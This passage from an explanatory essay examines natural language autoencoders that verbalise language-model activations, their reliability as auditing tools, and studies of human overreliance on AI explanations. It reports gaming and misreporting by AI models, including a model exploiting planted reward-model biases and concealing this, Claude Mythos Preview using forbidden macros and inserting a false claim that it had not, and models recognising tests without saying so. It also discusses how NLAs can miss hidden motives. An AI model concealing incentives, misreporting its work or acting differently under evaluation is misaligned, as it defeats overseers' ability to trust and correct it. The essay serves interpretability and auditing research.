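Here p is a token's current probability, q is its probability after the warm start, and the sum runs over all tokens. If there were only two possible tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 after the warm start, the penalty would be 0 as long as those probabilities stayed the same. If they moved to 0.9 and 0.1, it would be 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The verbaliser can still change how it writes, but only if the reconstruction improves enough to outweigh the penalty.

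A verbaliser could also write readable English that contains a hidden code, for example in the order of its sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### The fraction of variance explained

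Developers report how well an NLA rebuilds activations as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / V

V is the variance, the average squared error of a system that always predicts the average activation, regardless of the description. If the NLA's error is 0.35 and the variance is 1.0, the FVE is 1 − 0.35 / 1.0, or 0.65. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

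The warm start typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE formula only compares lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of the statements in the descriptions are true. Descriptions often contain false details, and Šekrst and Geld dispute that a good reconstruction shows that a description is true.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and they describe only selected parts of long ones.

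### Replacing the rabbit with a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their NLAs on several puzzling or already familiar behaviours, and used other methods to check what the descriptions indicated. One was the couplet by Claude Opus 4.6, where the descriptions of activations at the end of the first line already mentioned the rhyme word, "rabbit".

To find out whether this information influenced the second line, the researchers edited the description. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a difference Δ, and added it to Opus's own activation h at that position:

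h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the others produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is the same kind of evidence as the answer "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment, but weaker. The edited description contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the intervention may just have made those words more likely everywhere. In a stricter version, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

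### From "rewarded" to "penalised"

Another experiment avoided the problem of naming the desired output. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did.

The researchers changed the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and used the difference to alter the activation at a single token in the system prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they applied a random change. The edit included no instruction to give odd numbers, so the effect must have depended on what the change implied about which number to choose.

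Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may have responded to the change as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The state affects the answer, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to predict what the model will do, but it matters more if an auditor reports that the model knowingly disobeyed its user.

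The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the version of Opus that Anthropic sells to developers.

### Replies in Russian and an ignored calculator

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the model began to write in it. They did so even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint of Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

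The researchers guessed that the model had trained on faulty examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Such examples would reward a model for guessing the user's "real" language from slight hints. The researchers searched the training data and found some. This is impressive because the descriptions led them to something nobody had known to look for. Showing that these examples caused the behaviour would require training the model without them and checking whether the behaviour stopped.

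In another case, the researchers gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and reported that result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they contributed more to the final answer than the tool's result did.

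The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph shows which number determined the answer, but not whether the model intended to mislead. Each of these checks tested one part of a description and left the rest unconfirmed.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

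A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in the transcript, and may say so only when asked afterwards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

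Asking the model afterwards can't establish what it had recognised during the conversation, because the question may prompt it to put the clues together. This method also relies on an honest answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used an NLA to generate a description for each of 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript. Another language model checked whether any description referred to a test, and its judgements agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The team counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one description referred to a test.

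| Transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Anthropic reports that the model never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding transcripts. The NLA measure was above 5% on ten of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model's written text never mentioned being tested.

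Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so if one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The figure for real conversations is lower than that, so such mistakes must be rarer there and can't easily explain the 26%. But an NLA might make more of them on text that looks like a test.

The researchers ran two further experiments. In the first, they altered the model's activations to make it more or less inclined to treat the situation as a test, and the NLA measure rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried. In the second, they had Claude rewrite prompts to sound more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

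Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't accept that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. Their objection seems right, because a person can notice that a question sounds like an exam without concluding that someone is examining her, and only that conclusion would give her a reason to behave better.

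The percentages also don't estimate how often the model suspects a test. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, partly because the 50 tokens often didn't include the passage where it did so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

A better check would use a model for which we know, in each case, whether it recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to build one by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol matched the presence of test cues fairly well. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the system prompt said that the interaction was an evaluation. Probes, activation oracles and a third method could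 not reliably predict the symbol from earlier activations. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs, which might do better, but the result is a reason to test them this way before relying on the 26%.

### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model with a known flaw. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models (models that score another model's answers during training). One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training led the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this.

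An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved so oddly. To win, it had to establish that the model had information about these biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions linking the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

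This is a large improvement, although agents with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of attempts. An auditor could run the agent many times. If each run had an independent 13% chance of producing a correct report, twenty runs would produce at least one 94% of the time. But the auditor would also get many wrong reports and would need a way to identify the correct ones.

The choice of layer also gave the NLA an advantage. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in the other experiments, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost immediately,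 so the NLA added nothing.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) develops tests closer to ordinary audits. In one, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to name the native language of an essay's author. It did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the essay, for nearly every phrasing of the question. Its activations apparently contained information about the author that it didn't use when it answered from the essay.

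Another test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA by giving it activations from many layers and earlier positions, and by briefly rewarding true statements. These changes helped on most tests but not on the hint test. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, running the model again without a colleague's note would help a refused loan applicant learn whether the note caused the refusal, but a better verbaliser wouldn't.

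### "Turning Claude's thoughts into text"

Anthropic announced the method under the title *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text*. In the announcement, Anthropic says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and compares them to activity in the human brain. It also contrasts NLAs with earlier tools whose results researchers had to interpret, writing that an NLA "does speak for itself—literally".

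Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, then test those with other methods that often take more resources. They write that the verbaliser is itself a black box, since nobody can tell which part of an activation led it to write a particular sentence. They add that it might include its own inferences. An NLA describes what information a state contains, but they say it can't currently show what algorithm the model uses.

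Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement for news reports that NLAs reveal what models really think. They worry that a regulator who reads such reports will treat a description as testimony, or take the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence. Their criticism is fair when applied to the title and opening, but the announcement later warns that descriptions can be wrong, gives an example of an invented quotation, and repeats the advice about themes and independent checks. The paper isn't entirely cautious either. Its summary refers to cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested.

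The difference matters most when a description attributes a motive to a model. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Anyone can see from the script that the line is false, but the claim that the model meant it to mislead a grader comes from the NLA.

According to Bazzani and Mossing, Anthropic has since used NLAs while training Claude Opus 4.8, again to look for unspoken reasoning about graders. Its researchers can follow the paper's advice because they can edit the model's activations, draw attribution graphs and search the training data, none of which a regulator could do with only the descriptions.

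## Whether a description that rebuilds a state is true

An NLA's training rewards a description if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor can rebuild an activation just as well from a false description as from a true one. If they are right, a high FVE is not good evidence that the descriptions are true.

### Finding a state without explaining it

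Their example is a description with two clauses. One lists words that activate the state, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and the other interprets the state as a decision by the model to soften bad news.

The reconstructor uses the clause about words to identify which state to rebuild. The clause about bad news is a claim about what that state does, which is what an auditor wants to know, but it may add nothing to the reconstruction. If so, someone could delete it, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstructor would rebuild the state just as accurately.

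If the clause does change the reconstruction, the reward depends on how close the new estimate is to the activation. Suppose the activation is (4, 2), and the reconstructor produces (4, 1) from the description with the true clause and (4, 3) from the one with the false clause. Both estimates have a squared error of 1, so both descriptions get the same reward. If the false clause had led to (4, 2), its description would have received the higher reward.

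Šekrst and Geld compare a description that rebuilds a state to a witness's description of a suspect in a police line-up. The witness's description may be good enough for the police to pick out the suspect, but it doesn't establish what he did on the night of the crime. The Dallas intervention was a stronger test because it checked how the "Texas" features affected Haiku's answer.

The argument shows that the training objective permits false descriptions, but not that training produces them. True descriptions might rebuild activations better than false ones in practice, because both halves of an NLA start as language models that learned ordinary English.

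### Deleting true and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such a tendency by removing single claims from descriptions and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, it rose more when the removed claim was true than when it was false. This is a fair reply to the strongest reading of the argument, because it shows that reconstruction error is related to truth. But the results were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

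Removing a false claim also harmed the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, not to whether it is true. If a text is about trademarks, "copyright law" is false but points the reconstructor towards the right kind of activation, while "a bread recipe" doesn't. True claims would still help most on this account, because they are usually the closest.

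The test covered only claims about the input text, such as its topic. Researchers can check these by reading the text, but they can't check a claim like "the model is deciding to soften bad news" that way. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the faces and asked people to explain their choice. Many people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The psychologists knew this because they had recorded the original choice, but nobody has such a record of a model's decisions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their result doesn't extend to claims about the model's thinking.

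They had also expected that if false claims help less, training would gradually remove them, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

The words describing the state's role also affected the reconstruction. When researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised", the reconstruction changed enough to alter which numbers Opus 4.6 chose.

Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from altering Opus's activation and observing its answers, not from the reconstruction score. A false word that led the reconstructor to produce the same reconstruction would have scored just as well.

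They propose making the procedure a routine check. An auditor would edit the clause about softening bad news, as in the rabbit experiment. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the score doesn't support the clause. If it changes more, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its replies become blunter. This would take fairly little work because the NLA supplies both the place to intervene and the change to make. The auditor should also try an unrelated change of the same size, since Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels showed how large an effect can come from merely disturbing the model.

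### How many claims does the text support?

A *confabulation* is a fluent claim in an explanation that is false or has no basis in what the explanation describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, the input text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities such as people and places, and 24% of claims about details. These results fit their advice to read descriptions for themes, although the text did not support 36% of the thematic claims.

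The rates are worse for the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split descriptions into claims and compare each with the text.

| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description they take up |
|---|---|---|
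| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One text explained that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description of the activation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and as Tracy Ellzell, and his last name as Scott Gellell. All of these names are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text was about somebody's real name, and two of them resemble "Grizzell".

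Descriptions like this one can be useful despite their errors. The judge model, given only the descriptions, picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time for each of the four NLAs.

These rates depend on how the judge splits up a description and how strict the judge is. They also measure agreement with the text, which isn't quite the same as truth about the model's state. If a model misread a text, a description that correctly reported the misreading would count as a confabulation. Such misreadings probably explain few of the errors, because a model that misread three-quarters of what it was given would be of little use.

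Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs for three open models. A combined measure of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE during training, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But neither these results nor the flat rate at Anthropic suggests that training for reconstruction makes descriptions more accurate.

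### An NLA that started on false descriptions

The researchers who planted the sentence about Carthage ran another experiment with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. They asked Claude to make every statement in one NLA's warm-start summaries false. For a text advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

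After this warm start, they trained the NLA for reconstruction as usual and compared it with one that had started on ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of activations from 1,000 new texts.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
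| Claims judged true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up with almost the same FVE as the ordinary NLA, although the judge rejected 99.3% of its claims. The ordinary NLA's claims were about ten times as likely to be true, but training for reconstruction made them less accurate than they had been after the warm start.

The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions reconstruct activations so well. Claude's summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was invented, and an activation depends heavily on the token at its own position. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary summaries, which covers the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67.

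The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way. If Claude tended to replace Latin America with Portugal, the reconstructor could learn that "Portuguese" means Latin American, but an auditor who didn't know this would be misled.

The researchers call the rejected claims "implausible" rather than false because a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably be right about the computation. They used a small, fairly old model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic, and they relied on an AI judge. Even their ordinary NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so descriptions of larger models may be more trustworthy. But the Opus NLA had an FVE of only 0.61. A company therefore can't use a high FVE as evidence that its descriptions are accurate.

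### Why one wrong word costs so little

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released NLA's reconstructor as a judge. Given an activation from Qwen2.5-7B and two descriptions, the judge selects the description whose reconstruction is closer in direction to the activation. This gives the NLA an advantage over a human reader, who doesn't know the activation.

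When the alternative described a different conversation, the judge chose the NLA's original description in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model create the alternative by changing one claim in the original, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The judge chose the original in only 60.2% of these comparisons. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the judge may have done no better than chance.

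Changing a single claim in a description increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by only 0.06 degrees on average, compared with 23.86 degrees for using a description of another conversation. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the angle by 1.78 degrees, so a true description that has been reworded scores worse on this measure than one with a false claim and otherwise almost the same wording.

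The 60.2% figure probably understates the reconstructor's sensitivity to truth. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original claim is true, but Lek and colleagues' judge rejected over 90% of claims from Anthropic's NLA for this model. If "trademark" was also invented, the judge had no basis for choosing it over "copyright". The near-zero change in the angle doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is better evidence for Šekrst and Geld's argument.

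Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, since a similar test had only a 28% success rate at detecting a topic that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so it seems to depend on the gist.

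False wording can also become a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor. Dingeto trained small NLAs on templated stories and marketplace scenes, so the true content was always known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false claims. The verbaliser's wording worked because the two had trained together, and it mostly stopped working with a reconstructor trained separately.

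Denamganaï found little sign of such a private code in the released NLA. When another model reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would if the description were replaced with one of a different conversation. Private codes are therefore a demonstrated risk of the method, but probably not the main reason current descriptions are wrong.

### Giving a model only the text

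A true description of a model's state may still reveal nothing beyond what the input text already contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two verbalisation methods that predate NLAs. LIT trains a verbaliser to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training.

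Earlier researchers had tested these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. The target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser must answer "dollar" from the activations. As a control, Li and colleagues gave a model of the same type the text and the question, but not the activations.

| Average accuracy over six tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
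|---|---|---|
| LIT, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The benchmark is meant to test whether a verbaliser can read a model's activations. If a model scores just as well without the activations, a verbaliser could get a high score by recovering the country's name and using its own knowledge of currencies. The control shows that the benchmark can't rule this out for LIT, though it doesn't prove that LIT does it.

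Li and colleagues therefore trained a target model on facts about invented people in an invented world, such as their favourite foods. Verbalisers that had not learned these facts got every question wrong. They then taught the facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. LIT now answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none can have come from facts the target had learned. An auditor would have concluded that the target had information that only the verbaliser had.

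Newer methods can do better, as the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues showed with their own questions about invented people.

Bazzani and Mossing's native-language test of NLAs included this control. Qwen3-8B also did better with descriptions than with the text when they asked it about a blogger's age group and the period when a book was written.

This is better evidence than the older benchmarks, because the descriptions gave more accurate answers than the text did. But the verbaliser may have inferred the author's language from traces of the text in the activation, so the result doesn't prove that Qwen had already inferred it. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. Comparing descriptions with text therefore requires questions that are hard for the model under study, and the same questions may be useless for a stronger model.

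### Why a missing description proves little

An auditor can't conclude that a model isn't deceiving anyone just because a verbaliser never mentions deception. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that a verbaliser can fail to report a state that is plainly present. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without stating it. They then trained activation oracles on different versions of Qwen and asked them to name the secret word.

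Oracles did worst on the model they had trained on, where one would expect them to do best. In the clearest case, oracles trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for those trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word.

A probe could identify the word from the oracle's activations well above chance, so the oracle had encoded the word but did not output it. Undoing part of the oracle's training in its middle layers made the right word more likely again. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model with the secret word "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon".

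One likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret, which was in the background of every training example but was rarely the answer to a question. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiments covered only five words and one base model. The results still suggest that training a special oracle on a suspicious model may give an auditor a worse tool.

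Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test NLAs, but the reconstruction loss could lead to a similar problem. The reconstructor adds the same list of numbers to every estimate. If a state is the same in all the activations the reconstructor trains on, this list can supply it even if the description leaves it out. A motive present in every conversation might therefore go unmentioned even if the FVE were perfect. This is an inference from the formula, and testing it would require training an NLA on a model with such a motive.

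NLAs can also miss a state because they read the wrong layer. Bazzani and Mossing used an NLA trained on layer 24 to test six models with secret words. It revealed the words more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer, even though it had not been trained on that layer.

### Rewarding true statements, and stopping early

The most direct way to make the descriptions more accurate is to reward true claims. After ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing trained for another 50 rounds, using a language model to reward claims it could confirm from the text and penalise those it could refute. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, and results on other tests fell little, except in detecting concepts the researchers had inserted.

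With this reward applied throughout training, the verbaliser learned to write vague, hedged descriptions, which are hard to refute. The reward also can't cover claims about what a state does, because the judge can check claims only against the text.

Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers but has to rebuild only layer 24. Across the versions they trained, all the scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal when a book was written or which technique the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. They suggest that the verbaliser replaced this information with details that were more useful for rebuilding the activation. If so, developers who pick the version with the highest FVE may pick a worse auditing tool.

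### Rewarding more than a single guess

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right, 4 when it points left, and 2 when it points up or down, for an average of 2.

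Now suppose the description correctly indicates that the activation is horizontal. Guessing "right" gives an error of 0 or 4, so the average is still 2. The description has ruled out half the possibilities but earns no extra reward. For guesses of length 1, the smallest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal".

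An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the description "horizontal" lets the reconstructor identify right as the correct direction, so the description is rewarded. The reconstructor learns which activations are possible given a description, instead of only their average.

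The table compares NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained with each method. The prediction score, out of 100, measures how well a reader of the description could tell whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Model described | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Prediction score, ordinary NLA | Prediction score, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
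| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims for all three models and was about as useful overall, but most of its claims were still unsupported by the text. The reward still depends on how well a description predicts the activation, so a false claim can still be rewarded if it improves the prediction. Lek and colleagues also note that they ran the two methods differently, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

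### Making the model easier to read

Dingeto changes the model being described instead of the NLA. During the model's training, a method called RECAP adds simple classifiers that must read chosen facts from its activations. The total loss is

L = L(text) + w × L(classifiers)

where L(text) measures how badly the model predicts text, L(classifiers) measures how badly the classifiers do, and w sets how much they count. The model can lower this total by storing the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read.

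With RECAP, new NLAs stated the chosen facts from the artificial stories correctly nearly every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model predicted text about as well as before. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. New probes could read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbaliser stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with nearly 0% without RECAP.

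The probes may therefore be the more useful result. They could check a verbaliser's claims, scoring a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When Dingeto edited descriptions to mislead the reconstructor, the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for false claims, but the probes still distinguished true from false claims 95% of the time.

But developers have to choose the facts before or during training, so they can't include a motive they haven't thought of. Finding such motives is the main reason to use an NLA, since a probe can check directly for anything developers already know to look for.

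### Marking which claims someone has tested

None of these repairs shows whether a claim like "the model is deciding to soften bad news" is true. Šekrst and Geld propose that developers put such claims in a separate field from those that only identify the state, and label them as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also propose that developers publish the confabulation rate for claims that readers can check against the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that readers can't check.

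Separate fields would be an easy improvement, although a language model would probably have to sort the claims and would make mistakes. The minimum estimate is harder to defend, because claims about processing are not wrong more often just because they are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the two rates may differ.

They are pessimistic about the cases that matter most. They argue that nobody has an independent record of a hidden goal to compare a description with, except in models whose motives were deliberately planted. Their own steering test partly solves this problem. If a description attributes an answer to a wish to please a grader, an auditor can weaken the supposed state, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes. A change would show that the state affects the answer as the description predicts, which is enough to act on, even if it remains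 unclear whether "wish" is the right word for the state.

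## How scores and explanations change people's judgement

An auditor who can edit a model's activations can test a description of them, but a loan officer has no way to test the explanation he reads beside a prediction. He has to decide whether to follow the model using only the applicant's file, the prediction and a few sentences of reasons. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on people in this position, and the results are often discouraging.

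### Four outcomes that studies confuse

Suppose the bank adds written explanations to its predictions and wants to know whether they help. It could ask its loan officers whether they trust the model more or feel they understand it better. It could also test whether the officers can predict the model's output for a new applicant, or count how many of their decisions are correct. Researchers have used all of these measures, and have often treated a good result on one as evidence about the others.

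Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared two ways of testing an AI's explanations. Participants judged from pictures of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it with either a list of the main ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of meals it had classed as similar. In one experiment, 65 people who were given these explanations made the decision themselves. In another, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead.

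| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 (people making decisions) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they were much worse at catching its mistakes. They felt they understood both versions equally well. A company that chose between the versions by asking users which they trusted would have picked the one whose mistakes users were more likely to miss, and testing whether users could predict the AI would have shown no difference between them.

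Explanations improved decisions overall. People who received them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation and 46% for people who had no AI. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation.

### More agreement without more accuracy

A loan officer reviews 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. These invented numbers show what can happen when the bank adds explanations:

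| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions he accepts (of 80) | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong predictions he accepts (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 74 |

He now agrees with the model 82 times instead of 74. He accepts four more right predictions, but also four more wrong ones, so his accuracy stays the same. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs *overreliance*. If the explanations had led him to accept everything, he would have made 80 correct decisions, more than he makes now, but he would have caught none of the model's errors.

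Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, observed something similar in a study of 308 Americans. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, links to sources, both, or neither.

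| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers. Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise was small for wrong answers, but there was no evidence in the analysis that the effect differed between the two. People also rated how well Theta had justified its answers. When Theta gave an explanation, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

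Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta was wrong and gave no reasons, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%.

Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. This explains why participants agreed with wrong answers more readily than with right ones. Theta was also wrong far more often than a good chatbot would be on such questions. If it had been right 95% of the time, the same changes in agreement would have raised people's accuracy by about ten percentage points, because there would have been few wrong answers to accept, but people would still have been no better at noticing them.

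### Explanations with nothing in them

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher approached people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% agreed if she added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed if she added "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

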